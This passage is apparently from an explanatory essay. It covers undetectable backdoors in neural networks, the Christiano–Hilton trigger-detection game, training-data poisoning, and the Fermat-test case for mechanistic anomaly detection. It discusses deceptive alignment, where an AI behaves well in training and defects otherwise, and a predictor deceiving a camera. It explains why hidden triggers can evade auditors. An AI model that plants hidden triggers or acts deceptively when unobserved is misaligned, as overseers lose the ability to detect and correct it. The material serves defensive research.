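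The backdoor key is z, the list of signs written as +1s and −1s, and the same z works for every image. Adding z to an image x changes every pixel by one step of brightness, and A(x + z) = Ax + Az, where Az is almost zero.

Bogdanov and colleagues define the *strength* of the backdoor as a ratio. On top is the smallest distance between two outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve with different inputs, even with all the weights. Underneath is the largest distance that the key ever leaves between the outputs for x and x + z. Ignoring constants and other small factors, they prove that

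> strength ≥ (α/β) · 2^(n/m) / √(nm)

For the million-pixel photograph, 2^(n/m) is about 10³⁰. If the later layers preserve distances exactly, the strength is about 10²⁵.

The theorem also limits how much the weights can reveal about the tampering. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the greatest advantage that any test could have in telling them apart, however much computing it uses. Between honest and backdoored networks, including all their weights, this distance is

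> Õ(√(m/n))

where the tilde means that the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. So the more the first layer compresses its input, the stronger the backdoor and the fainter its traces.

The backdoor still leaves a trace, which an auditor can look for by squaring all the weights in the first layer and adding them up. For the photograph network, this total averages 10 billion when the network is honest. Planting z removes almost all the random variation in one direction from each row, which lowers the average by about 10,000. But the total for an honest network typically varies by about 140,000, so an auditor using this test would identify a network correctly only about 51% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no test, even with unlimited computing, can improve on this advantage over chance by more than constant and logarithmic factors. An auditor who had about 2,000 networks,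 all honest or all separately backdoored, could combine the evidence and be right about 95% of the time.

Cryptographers would not call an advantage of this size negligible. The 2022 construction gives an auditor with bounded computing power a smaller advantage, but it offers no protection against an auditor with unlimited computing power. The 2026 construction gives every auditor the same small advantage, regardless of computing power.

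### Collisions in honest networks

The two kinds of network are so similar because honest ones have collisions too. Let N(A) be the number of sign lists that balance every row of A to the chosen precision. The probability density of a first layer made by Snoogle is then

> planted density of A = honest density of A × N(A) / (average of N)

A first layer with twice as many solutions is twice as likely to come out of Snoogle's procedure, because Snoogle could have started from any of them. If every first layer had the same number of solutions, the two distributions would be identical. The proof mainly has to show that the number of solutions, N(A), varies very little across honest first layers when m is much smaller than n.

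An honestly trained network of this kind therefore almost always has colliding inputs as good as Snoogle's. Its weights determine these inputs, but nobody can feasibly find them. Unlike with the locked file, nobody hid anything, and there was never a key. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that this is unusual because cryptography normally depends on careful design that a small change can ruin, whereas random compression is an ordinary part of machine learning.

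Under the cost-based definition, an honest network knows its collisions only relative to an unbounded elicitor with a large enough budget. It doesn't know them at all under the use-based definition, because it can sort photographs of clothes well without ever using a colliding pair.

### What the weights, the key and the pair reveal

The fact that somebody tampered with a backdoored network of this kind is easy to confuse with the fact that the list z makes distant inputs collide.

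| Question | Bounded auditor, weights only | Unbounded elicitor, weights only | Bounded auditor, weights and z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which lists cause collisions? | Infeasible | Finds all of them by exhaustive search | Confirms z with one multiplication |
| Did somebody tamper with the network? | Little better than guessing | Little better than guessing | Yes, almost certainly |

The weights determine that z causes collisions. The key z alone doesn't, because it is a completely random list of signs, and a thief who stole it without knowing which network it belonged to couldn't use it. A thief who also had the file could quickly confirm what z does. For that thief, the network knows that z causes collisions, but extracting this fact requires the key. Snoogle built the first layer around z, so it doesn't need the file to know this. The second clause of the cost-based definition therefore fails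 for Snoogle, as it did with the signing key.

An unbounded elicitor who searched the weights would find z among many other lists that cause collisions, but could not tell which one Snoogle had planted. Finding collisions isn't evidence of tampering, since networks that nobody tampered with have them too.

Only somebody with both the weights and z can detect the tampering. Nobody could feasibly have found z by searching an untampered network, so whoever has it must have chosen it before making the weights. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that trainers could use this to prove that a network is theirs. The trainer reveals z, and anyone can check it by querying the network on z and on an input of all zeros, then comparing the outputs.

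This proof works only because the trainer's computing power is limited. With unlimited computing power, Snoogle could have trained an honest network and searched for a suitable z afterwards, and the pair would look practically the same. So whether the pair reveals the tampering depends on the computing power of both the trainer and the auditor.

A bank worried about this can control the random numbers instead of trying to detect tampering later. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply them, or that several parties generate them together so that no one party can choose the result. The bank would also need proof that the trainer used them.

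### Ankle boots

Bogdanov and colleagues tested their backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 small grey images of clothing. Their first layer turned 784 pixels into 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the network's output identified the type of garment correctly about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so a network that meets the three conditions can still be useful. When they added an enlarged version of z to a picture of an ankle boot, the network placed the altered picture much closer to the original than to another picture of an ankle boot.

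The theorem guarantees very little for a network of this size, because n/m is only about 3, so 2^(n/m) is about 8 and √(m/n) is more than a half. Snoogle can make the collisions much closer by balancing the rows more tightly, but this also makes the weights easier to tell from honest ones, at least in principle. Bogdanov and colleagues did not estimate how much easier, so the experiment demonstrates the collisions but does not prove statistical undetectability at this scale.

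In another experiment, they balanced the rows far more tightly, using a single layer that compressed 100 numbers to 10. The planted list gave an output of length 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best list found by three other algorithms gave 0.03. An honest layer of that size almost certainly has no list as good as the planted one, so an exhaustive search would prove tampering. With tighter balancing, then, the weights do settle whether the layer was tampered with, but nobody can feasibly read the answer from them, so the case resembles the locked file rather than the pad file. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no feasible test could tell the tampered layer from an honest one, but they have not proved it. If the rows are balanced too tightly, a standard algorithm for finding short lattice vectors recovers the planted list and exposes Snoogle's tampering.

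Bogdanov and colleagues mention two 2026 papers that extend such backdoors to practical image classifiers. The papers' claims that these backdoors are undetectable rest on limits to computing or on experiments.

### The lattice results of November 2026

Both constructions depend on hard lattice problems, and on November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum algorithm for some of them. It applies to *structured* lattices, which HAWK and NIST's lattice standards use because the lattices' symmetry saves space and time. In a simple case, shifting every number in a lattice vector one place to the right, and changing the sign of the one that wraps round, gives another vector in the lattice. For example, if (1, 2, 3, 4) is in the lattice, so is (−4, 1, 2, 3). The new algorithm exploits this kind of structure. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography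 results* that the most practical attacks on lattice cryptography essentially ignore it.

For vectors with a fixed number of blocks, each containing n numbers, the running time is roughly n raised to a multiple of log n. This grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, adds that against the current standards the algorithm is much slower than earlier attacks. It would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even for the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Those standards keep each block at 256 numbers and add blocks for greater security, whereas the speed-up appears as the blocks get longer. CIRG expects the attack to improve.

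The 2022 backdoor relies on the difficulty of finding short vectors in *arbitrary* lattices. A method that works only on lattices with a special symmetry doesn't make the problem easier for other lattices, so the proof still holds. According to CIRG, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream systems of either kind. Other results in the same release strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence for their security, though HAWK also looked secure before somebody found the right symmetry.

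A fast quantum algorithm for arbitrary lattices would undermine the original proof for the 2022 backdoor, which assumes that even quantum computers can't solve the lattice problem. But as Collins and colleagues note, a later proof assumes only that ordinary computers can't solve it, so an auditor without a quantum computer might be no better off.

If ordinary computers could solve these problems too, the proof that outsiders can't find collisions in the 2026 networks would fail. If outsiders could then find collisions as good as Snoogle's, producing z would no longer prove that anyone had planted it. The auditor still couldn't tell from the weights alone whether somebody had tampered with the network, because the √(m/n) limit doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve.

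## Catching a hidden trigger while the model runs, and what the training record adds

The bank can't tell from the weights whether Snoogle tampered with its classifier. It may not need to, because a backdoor does harm only when somebody uses it, and the bank sees every application before it pays out a loan. With the signature backdoor, the auditor could recognise a submitted trigger because the signature check was visible. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked when a defender can recognise a trigger if the attacker may change the model in any way.

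### The game

They define a successful defence by a game over a class of yes-or-no classifiers, such as all networks of a certain size.

1. The attacker chooses an honest classifier f from the class and the distribution that applications come from.
2. Chance draws one application x* from that distribution. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored classifier f* from the class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of applications overall.
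4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random application x, or f* with x*.

The rule for f* is

> Pr[f*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε  and  f*(x*) ≠ f(x*)

The defender can read every weight, draw more applications and run the classifier on them. It wins if it then correctly says which pair it received, which it would do half the time by guessing. The defender's *confidence* is its chance of winning against the best attacker, who knows the defender's method.

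The trigger must be chosen at random after the attacker chooses f, or the defender could never win. For example, if every classifier in the class approves exactly one application, an attacker who saw the trigger before choosing f could make f approve only the trigger and f* approve only some other random application. Whichever pair the defender received, the classifier would approve one random application and reject the one in front of the defender, so even unlimited computing power would not help tell the two cases apart.

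In the actual game, the attacker must commit to f before the trigger is drawn at random. Suppose f approves only application 7, and the trigger turns out to be application 1,234. Since f rejects 1,234, f* has to approve it, and a classifier in this class can approve only one application. If all applications are equally likely, the defender wins almost every time by raising the alarm whenever the classifier approves the application it is given.

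### A defender with unlimited computing power

For a defender with no limit on computation, Christiano and colleagues found the best possible confidence up to a constant factor:

> max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

VC is the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of inputs to which its members can give every possible combination of yes and no answers. In the example above it is 1, because no classifier there approves two applications. For neural networks it is close to the number of weights, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plain account of this work by its researchers.

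Suppose the VC dimension is a million and f* may differ from f on one application in a billion. The defender draws 200 million random applications, labels them with the classifier it received, and trains a new classifier from scratch on the results. The chance that f and f* differ on at least one of these applications is at most a fifth. So all the labels usually match f's, and the best learning method then predicts f's answer on the application in question with an error rate of at most 0.5%.

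The defender repeats this perhaps 2,000 times, with a fresh sample each time. If most of the new classifiers disagree with the one the defender received about the current application, the defender raises the alarm. A larger sample would make each new classifier more accurate, but would also be more likely to include an altered answer.

With these numbers the defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time, and no method can guarantee more than 99.95%. If f* may instead differ from f on one application in a million, the defender can do no better than guess. The attacker can then use a million applications on which the class allows every combination of answers, and change only the answer on the trigger. The other answers give the defender no information about what the answer on the trigger should have been.

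### Punctured keys and obfuscated programs

The learning method in that proof takes exponential time. If an efficient method can learn every classifier in the class from random examples, the defender can use it instead, and the defence runs in polynomial time. But Christiano and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than a coin toss for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which can express about as much as neural networks can. Their proof assumes that two cryptographic tools exist.

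One is a *puncturable pseudorandom function*. An ordinary pseudorandom function uses a secret key K to turn each input into a bit, and without the key these bits look random. If the function is puncturable, the owner of K can also make a punctured key, which gives the right bit on every input except one and reveals nothing about the bit on that input. But in a standard construction, as Boneh, Lewi and Wu note, the punctured key reveals which input is missing. An attacker who wants to use that input as a hidden trigger needs another way to conceal it.

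*Indistinguishability obfuscation* does this. An obfuscator rewrites a program without changing the function it computes. The guarantee is that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, no feasible test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. This is weaker than guaranteeing that an obfuscated program reveals nothing beyond what people could learn by running it. Vitalik (2026) explains in *Obfuscation* that a 2001 result shows this stronger guarantee is impossible in general.

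The attacker obfuscates the first program below to get f and the last to get f*. The middle program appears only in the proof.

| Program | Answer on the trigger | Answer on every other input |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Computed with the full key | Computed with the full key |
| Middle | The correct bit, written into the program | Computed with the punctured key |
| Backdoored | The opposite bit, written into the program | Computed with the punctured key |

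The honest and middle programs compute the same function, so no feasible test can tell them apart after obfuscation. The middle and backdoored programs differ only in one bit written into them. Someone who has only the punctured key can't tell the correct bit from a random one, so they can't tell these two programs apart either. A feasible test that separated f from f* would have to separate one of these pairs, so no such test exists.

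An unbounded defender can try every key. One of them will reproduce the classifier's answers on all inputs, or on all inputs except the application being checked. In the second case, the defender flags the application. If an application is 128 bits long and the VC dimension is a million, the general theorem guarantees that this defender loses less than once in 10³¹ games.

### One classifier and two verdicts

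The fact in question is whether somebody altered this classifier's answer on this application. By the cost-based definition, the classifier knows this fact for the unbounded elicitor but not for any bounded elicitor without side information. This dependence on the elicitor, which in the earlier cases rested on a particular ciphertext or probe, is here a theorem about an entire class of programs. The theorem concerns the average over many games, not any single classifier.

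Every elicitor in the game needs the classifier, whereas an unbounded elicitor could find the two prime factors without the network that stored them. The trigger comes from the same distribution as ordinary applications, so even an unbounded elicitor who saw only the application would have to guess. The bounded and unbounded elicitors therefore need the network equally and differ only in how much they can compute.

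The strength of the result for bounded defenders depends mostly on the obfuscator. Earlier schemes relied on assumptions that cryptographers had invented for the purpose, and other cryptographers broke several of them. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) builds an obfuscator from four assumptions that people had already studied for other reasons. One is the hardness of learning with errors, the noisy equations behind Snoogle's random waves. Another concerns a relative of the discrete logarithm problem, which Shor's algorithm would solve on a large quantum computer. The main pressing question in the field, according to Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), is whether any obfuscator can withstand quantum computers. A defender with a large quantum computer might therefore belong with the unbounded elicitor in this case.

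Obfuscation of this kind is also far too slow to use. Vitalik puts the running time of the provably secure schemes above λ¹⁰, where λ is a security setting of 100 or more, and says running one would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. A newer scheme is much faster but relies on less tested assumptions, and Vitalik (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part II)*, judges it still infeasible. So the theorem's attacker is feasible only by the polynomial-time standard, and Snoogle couldn't plant this backdoor in practice, though it could already plant a signature backdoor.

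### Decision trees and a faulty calculator

Some classes of program have so much structure that a bounded defender wins easily. A *decision tree* applies a yes-or-no test to the input, then another that depends on the result, until it reaches an endpoint, or leaf, that gives the verdict. If every input is equally likely, a leaf reached after k different tests receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs.

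Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and the attacker may change the answers to fewer than one input in ten billion. At least 99% of the time, the honest tree sends a random input to a leaf that receives more than one input in 100,000. To change the answer on the trigger, the backdoored tree must send it to a leaf with the opposite answer. The two trees then disagree on every input that reaches both leaves. To keep this overlap below one in ten billion, the backdoored tree's leaf must receive far fewer inputs, so it comes after at least 17 questions. The defender follows the input down the tree, counts the questions, and raises the alarm at 17. This wins at least 99% of the time and takes no more computation than running the tree once.

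This defence uses only how the tree reached its answer on this input, not how the tree treats other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence *mechanistic*.

Rare internal events are not always easy to spot. Thomas Read found a counterexample among formulas built from "and" and "or". The normal formula outputs true when the last two of its n inputs are on. The backdoored one also outputs true when every input except the last is on. Written that way, it has a part that switches on extremely rarely, and a defender could watch for it. But Read found an equivalent formula in which every "and" and "or" receives each combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs. Nothing unusual happens inside this version when the trigger arrives, so a defender would have to rewrite it before there was a rare event to watch for.

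A defender can sometimes get the right answer without deciding whether the input is a trigger. *Backdoors in ML*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Alam and Saalmann (2026), gives the example of a calculator that is wrong on a few secret sums. To add 17 and 25 safely, the defender picks a random number such as 40, adds it to 17 and subtracts it from 25, then asks the calculator for 57 + (−15). The defender repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result. Each disguised sum is random, so it will rarely be one of the secret ones. The notes describe similar methods for functions close to linear or polynomial ones. Nobody knows how to disguise a loan application this way while preserving the correct answer.

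Efficient defence is thus possible whenever efficient learning is, and impossible for general circuits if obfuscation exists. It is unclear whether defence is often possible when efficient learning is not. Christiano and colleagues constructed one class of random functions that can be defended but not efficiently learned. Any two of these functions differ on about half of all inputs, so an attacker cannot make a change that affects only rare inputs, and the defender wins by default. Christiano and colleagues suggest shallow circuits, whose depth grows only logarithmically, as a more natural class that might also be defendable but not efficiently learnable. AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists finding a natural example as a central theoretical challenge.

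### With the key or the training record

The full key K would solve the bounded defender's problem. With it, the defender can compute the honest bit for the current application and compare it with the classifier's answer in a fraction of a second. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a record of training might help in a similar way with models that nobody backdoored on purpose, since the developers can observe the whole training process.

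How much a training record helps depends on how the trigger got into the model. If Snoogle planted the backdoor only by mislabelling some training examples, without touching the weights or the random numbers, then the training procedure learned the rule for which inputs are triggers from those examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, uses this to prove that anyone with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the same rule by running the same training again. An attacker therefore can't plant a rule that is infeasible to learn just by mislabelling examples.

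Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models told new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders trained on as many examples reached 85% to 93%. Under a hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Both the backdoored models and the defenders then stayed at about 50% accuracy on new lists. The backdoored models classified more than 80% of their training examples correctly, but only by memorising them.

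So a developer who kept the training data has the information needed to reconstruct a trigger rule that came from it. Finding the relevant examples may still be hard, because Kaneko's result assumes the defender already has a representative sample with correct labels.

The record is much less useful against Snoogle's random waves, where Snoogle tampered only with the starting numbers. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, the backdoor stays undetectable even if Snoogle reveals those numbers. The record could accurately list the data, the code and every random number, leaving out only how Snoogle got the numbers, and no feasible test would find anything wrong with it.

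If the bank supplies the random numbers instead, it needs a cryptographic proof that the trainer used them. Producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and Alam and Saalmann note that the proof doesn't show that the trainer chose the data honestly.

### Whether a log counts towards what the model knows

Under the cost-based definition, a training log is side information, so it counts as part of the elicitor's resources. A developer who has the log and an outside inspector who has only the weights can therefore disagree about whether the same model knows what it stores, and both can be right.

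If the log contains the key K, the developer still needs the classifier, because K gives the honest answer, not the answer this classifier gives. The classifier therefore knows, for the developer, whether somebody altered its answer on a given application, just as the locked file knew the name of the town for Anna. But if the log contains the line "changed the answer on application 1,234", the developer can answer the question without opening the classifier. The second clause then fails, which seems right because the information comes from the log.

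A complete log is harder to judge because the developer could use its data, code and random numbers to train the network again from the beginning. Anything the network contains is therefore also available from the log for the price of a training run. The network easily passes the second clause if that run costs $50 million and reading the fact from the existing network costs $10, but it may not pass if training takes a minute on a laptop. This makes what a network knows depend on the price of training another one, which is somewhat odd.

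A cleaner test is whether an unbounded elicitor would still need the log. It could answer the question about the obfuscated classifier without the log, because the classifier and the application already determine the answer and the log only makes it easier to find. But even an unbounded elicitor needed Snoogle's list of signs to detect the tampering in the clothing shop's network. It seems reasonable to count a log as a way of reading the network in the first case, and as a separate source of information in the second.

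### Networks that nobody obfuscated on purpose

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors as a model of *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training because it recognises that it is being trained, and behaves differently when the signs of training are missing. The honest classifier corresponds to a system that always cooperates, and the trigger corresponds to an input on which a deceptive system stops cooperating.

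ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated program with a punctured key. But most trained networks are already very hard to read, so a rare exception could be well hidden in one without any cryptography. No theorem guarantees that such a network will stay unreadable, and someone could find a better way to read it at any time.

The unbounded defender's success looks encouraging at first, because ε is probably small enough for the theorem to apply. If a deceptive model differed from a cooperative one on much more than 1/VC of its inputs, training would usually encounter and remove the differences.

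ARC doubts, however, that the defender's method would work on a deceptive model. The method relies on the trigger being chosen at random, so that random samples usually miss it, but a deceptive model would choose when to defect by its own reasoning. The method also trains new models from scratch, and whatever made the first model deceptive might make them deceptive too. Counting a decision tree's questions doesn't have this weakness, because it examines how the program reached its answer, but nobody has a comparable test for large networks.

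ARC therefore proposes a version of the game in which the defender also sees the attacker's computation, as a substitute for watching the training. In the obfuscated construction, that computation includes a short key that the defender can use to settle the question in one step. A log of ordinary training may contain trillions of words of data and a long series of weight updates, with no indication of which ones matter.

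## A predictor that relies on a distinction it cannot draw: the Fermat primality test

A training log helps only if the fact we want was present at some point in training. In the cases so far, somebody usually had the secret before it was hidden. Snoogle chose its key, and the programmer wrote "The town is Dover" before encrypting it. But a network might also give the same answer for two different reasons, with nothing in the network or its training record to show which reason applied. Paul Christiano's example, in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022), is an old method for recognising prime numbers.

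### Numbers that pass for primes

In 1640 Pierre de Fermat stated that if n is prime, then for every whole number a,

> aⁿ ≡ a (mod n)

which means that aⁿ and a leave the same remainder after division by n. For example, 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 7. But 2⁹ is 512, which leaves a remainder of 8 after division by 9, so 9 can't be prime. This calculation never finds the factor 3.

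The *Fermat test* picks a random number a smaller than n and passes n if aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. It is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits, because a computer can find the remainder of aⁿ by repeated squaring, keeping only the remainder at each step.

Some composite numbers (numbers with smaller factors) pass by luck. For example, 341 = 11 × 31 passes when a is 2 but fails when a is 3, where the remainder is 168. A second random choice of a usually exposes such a number. But *Carmichael numbers* are composite and pass for every a. They are named after Robert Carmichael, who found the first example, 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, according to *ghostbusting old factoring ideas* (2013).

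To see why 561 passes, take its three prime factors one at a time. Fermat's theorem implies that aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 after division by a prime p, unless p divides a. So a² leaves 1 after division by 3, a¹⁰ leaves 1 after division by 11, and a¹⁶ leaves 1 after division by 17. Since 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16, a⁵⁶⁰ leaves 1 in all three cases, and multiplying by a once more gives a⁵⁶¹ ≡ a. If one of the primes divides a, it also divides a⁵⁶¹, and the two remainders are both zero. So 3, 11 and 17 all divide a⁵⁶¹ − a, and therefore 561 does too:

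> a⁵⁶¹ ≡ a (mod 561) for every a

There are 1,229 primes below 10,000 and only seven Carmichael numbers. However, according to lecture notes from Stanford, mathematicians proved in 1994 that there are infinitely many Carmichael numbers.

### The evidence halfway through

The Miller–Rabin test, from the 1970s, also uses the intermediate results of the calculation. One usual way to compute 2⁵⁶¹ is to square repeatedly, also multiplying by 2 where the exponent requires it. This gives the following remainders after division by 561.

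| Exponent | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 17 | 35 | 70 | 140 | 280 | 561 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 359 | 263 | 166 | 67 | 1 | 2 |

The Fermat test compares only the last remainder with the starting number. Both are 2, so 561 passes. But 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67 after division by 561, and 67² is 4,489, which leaves 1. If x² leaves 1 after division by a prime p, then p divides x² − 1, or (x − 1) × (x + 1). A prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, so x can only leave 1 or p − 1. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 is composite.

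The same step also factors 561. Because 561 divides 66 × 68 but neither number alone, its largest common factors with 66 and 68, which are 33 and 17, are proper factors of 561.

UPF's *Primality testing* gives the general rule. For an odd prime p, write p − 1 as 2ˢ × t, where t is odd. If p doesn't divide a, then either aᵗ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p, or you get a remainder of p − 1 from aᵗ itself or from squaring it repeatedly, up to s − 1 times. For any odd composite number in place of p, at least three quarters of the possible choices of a break this rule. The chance that twenty random choices all satisfy it is therefore less than one in a trillion.

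### Searching with the weaker test

Christiano imagines that training has produced a network that runs the Fermat test, and that nobody can learn a better test. People notice that some numbers pass and come up with the idea of a prime to explain why. They then use the network to search for a large prime with some other property. If that property is rare among primes and common among composites, the search may return a Carmichael number.

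Suppose someone is searching for a prime of the form 1296k³ + 396k² + 36k + 1, with k at least 1. The first candidate, 1,729, passes the Fermat test for every a, even though it equals 7 × 13 × 19. The formula factors as (6k + 1)(12k + 1)(18k + 1), so it never produces a prime. Although the Fermat test is almost always right about random numbers, every number this search accepts is composite.

The network is analogous to the SmartVault's predictor, which predicts a good picture both when the diamond is safe and when somebody has deceived the camera. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the aim of telling these two cases apart. The Fermat test weakens the inference that a predictor must know about the tampering to predict the picture correctly. The number 561 passes the test because of a coincidence involving the primes 3, 11 and 17, and the network correctly predicts that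 it will pass without representing those primes anywhere.

A planner searching for actions that lead to good pictures could then choose one that deceives the camera, just as the search for a prime returned 1,729. One commenter on Christiano's post objected that this is a lack of ability, which more training data would fix, and that an AI system can hardly tamper with a camera by a method it doesn't know about. Christiano replied that the system only needs to predict that the picture will look good. It can try actions until one passes, without knowing why that action works.

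### Whether the network knows that 561 is composite

If the network squares in the order shown above, anyone who knows the Miller–Rabin test can tell from its activations that 561 is composite. They look for a 1 that comes straight after a number other than 1 or 560. This better method takes little computation, but the network itself still outputs "pass".

Christiano wrote in the comments that seeing the whole computation still doesn't reveal whether the number is prime or Carmichael. That is true for someone who has only the Fermat test, but someone who has the stronger test can usually tell the difference from the same steps. This is another case of elicitor-relativity, and the extra resource is mathematics that anyone can learn.

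The cost-based definition nevertheless gives an awkward answer because of its second clause. The person who recognises the 67 could have computed it without the network. For a 300-digit number this takes about a thousand squarings, which a laptop does in a fraction of a second. Reading the activations takes proportionally much less work, but the saving is trivial. It seems more sensible to say that the network doesn't know the number is composite, since it contributes almost nothing to finding out. The vault's owner, however, can't work out the future of the room without the predictor, so a better way of reading the predictor would easily satisfy the second clause.

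The network doesn't know under the use-based definition either, because it squares and multiplies in the same way for primes and Carmichael numbers, and nothing it does later depends on which it has.

Anna's key restores exactly what the programmer wrote in the locked file, but nobody put the statement "561 is composite" into the Fermat network in any form. A person who spots the 67 works that fact out from a number the network produced for another purpose. Anna's key also opens only messages encrypted for her, whereas the Miller–Rabin test works on every odd number above 1, and mathematicians discovered it without taking a secret from anyone.

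### The conjecture

Christiano hoped in 2022 that every case like the Fermat test could be fixed. He conjectured that if a program can give the same answer through two sufficiently distinct *mechanisms*, there is always an efficient way to determine which one produced a given answer.

A mechanism in this sense does not have to be a separate part of the network. Among 300-digit numbers, about one in 690 passes the Fermat test, and Christiano knew of no way to explain that rate without first working out how common primes are. So most numbers that pass do so "because" they are prime, even though the network has no component for primes.

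He had a simpler example in which an efficient method exists. The determinant of a two-by-two table of numbers is the product of one diagonal minus the product of the other. It is zero for the table with rows (2, 3) and (4, 6) because both products happen to equal 12. It is also zero for the table with rows (2, 3) and (0, 0), because each diagonal contains a zero. One can tell the two cases apart by replacing every nonzero number with a fresh random one and recalculating. The first determinant will almost certainly no longer be zero, while the second will still be zero.

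Christiano knew of no counterexamples. Primality testing came closest, but the conjecture holds there because of the Miller–Rabin test. He still put the chance at only about 20% that some formal version is both true and strong enough to rule out faked camera images. A claim about every possible program would have consequences throughout mathematics, and he thought that failing to find counterexamples was weak evidence when nobody could say precisely what makes two mechanisms distinct. He also doubted that anyone could find the better test automatically. A general procedure for turning the Fermat test into a correct one would have to produce, without using any facts about numbers, a test that mathematicians didn't find until the 1970s.

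### What it means to be able to distinguish

Benton, in *All of Joe Benton's Comments + Replies*, pointed out that "being able to distinguish" could mean either that there is an efficient method for determining which mechanism the model used on a given input, or that there is an efficient procedure for finding such a method given only the model. For prime numbers we have the method, but we don't have a general procedure that would have found it. A method does little to help the owner of the vault if nobody can find it.

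Christiano agreed that existence isn't enough, but thought the demand for a procedure was too strong if taken literally. Suppose someone obfuscates a program that outputs 1 when either of two conditions holds. There may be no feasible way to recover the two conditions from the obfuscated program alone. But whatever produced that program had the secret, so it could have put the same secret into a second program that tells the conditions apart. He therefore asked for a procedure that may also receive advice, provided the advice is no harder to learn than the model was.

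This excludes the backdoors of the earlier sections as counterexamples, because the attacker's secret can serve as the advice, but it doesn't exclude the Fermat test. Training could find that test without ever encountering anything that separates primes from Carmichael numbers, so there would be no secret to use as advice.

Another commenter suggested scrambling the input with an unknown function, so that someone who saw only the program's answers couldn't work out the reason for them. Christiano replied that, under the conjecture, the person can see the whole computation.

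He thought one stronger test might be within reach of such a procedure, since it resembles the Fermat test with one part altered. It replaces the number a with a + X, where X is an unknown, and multiplies out the power. With a equal to 1 and n equal to 5,

> (1 + X)⁵ = 1 + 5X + 10X² + 10X³ + 5X⁴ + X⁵

and 5 divides every coefficient except the first and last. This happens for every prime and for no composite number. For 561, the coefficient of X³ leaves a remainder of 187. A large n has far too many coefficients to write out, so the practical version treats Xʳ as 1 for some small r, which leaves only r of them to calculate. If a short instruction such as "put an unknown here" were enough to turn the Fermat test into this one, the instruction could serve as the advice. Christiano hadn't found such an instruction, and said that finding one would make him meaningfully more optimistic about the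 conjecture.

### Where it stands in 2026

Nobody has settled the conjecture, and ARC has mostly moved on to other problems. In a 2024 overview, ARC still treated telling mechanisms apart as a route to detecting deceptive models. In 2025, ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* precisely stated a related idea, that every sufficiently surprising property of a program has an explanation somebody can check.

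The conjecture concerns reversible circuits that turn 3n bits into 3n bits. When n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves randomly, each of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would therefore expect about a thousand such inputs, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if there were none. The conjecture says there is a polynomial-time checker that accepts some reasonably short piece of advice for every circuit with no such inputs, but accepts no advice for 99% of random circuits.

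Even if this is true, it doesn't give the vault's owner what they need. The Fermat test already has a good explanation, which covers both primes and Carmichael numbers. It accounts for how often numbers pass and why, but deciding which part applies to 561 requires another method.

In 2026 an ARC researcher wrote that nobody had turned the hope of detecting when a model gets good results "for the wrong reasons" into a well-defined conjecture, and that the problem had mostly been set aside. ARC is concentrating on explaining why models perform well at all. It plans to record each new structure as the model learns it during training, partly because cryptography suggests that people couldn't extract everything from the finished weights. This could expose a secret that a model had learned and then hidden, but it wouldn't obviously expose a distinction that the model had never learned to draw.

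Christiano returned to lead ARC the same year. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he says it is very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he gives less than even odds that finding them is tractable for neural networks. He still thinks explanations would help developers train models on the causes of what people observe, not only on the observations, though ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently. In a reply to a reader, he says that good explanations could predict whether an investigation would find something horribly wrong. Detecting a takeover that no investigation would uncover would still require unfinished philosophical work on how to refer to causes.

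Other researchers have built practical detectors without a complete theory. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares each new input with a set of trusted ones, using influence functions to estimate how much the model relies on the same parameters for both. This makes sense for a backdoor with its own weights. But a network running the Fermat test uses the same weights in the same way for 561 and the prime 563, so this comparison would probably find nothing unusual.

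### Excusing a failure by definition

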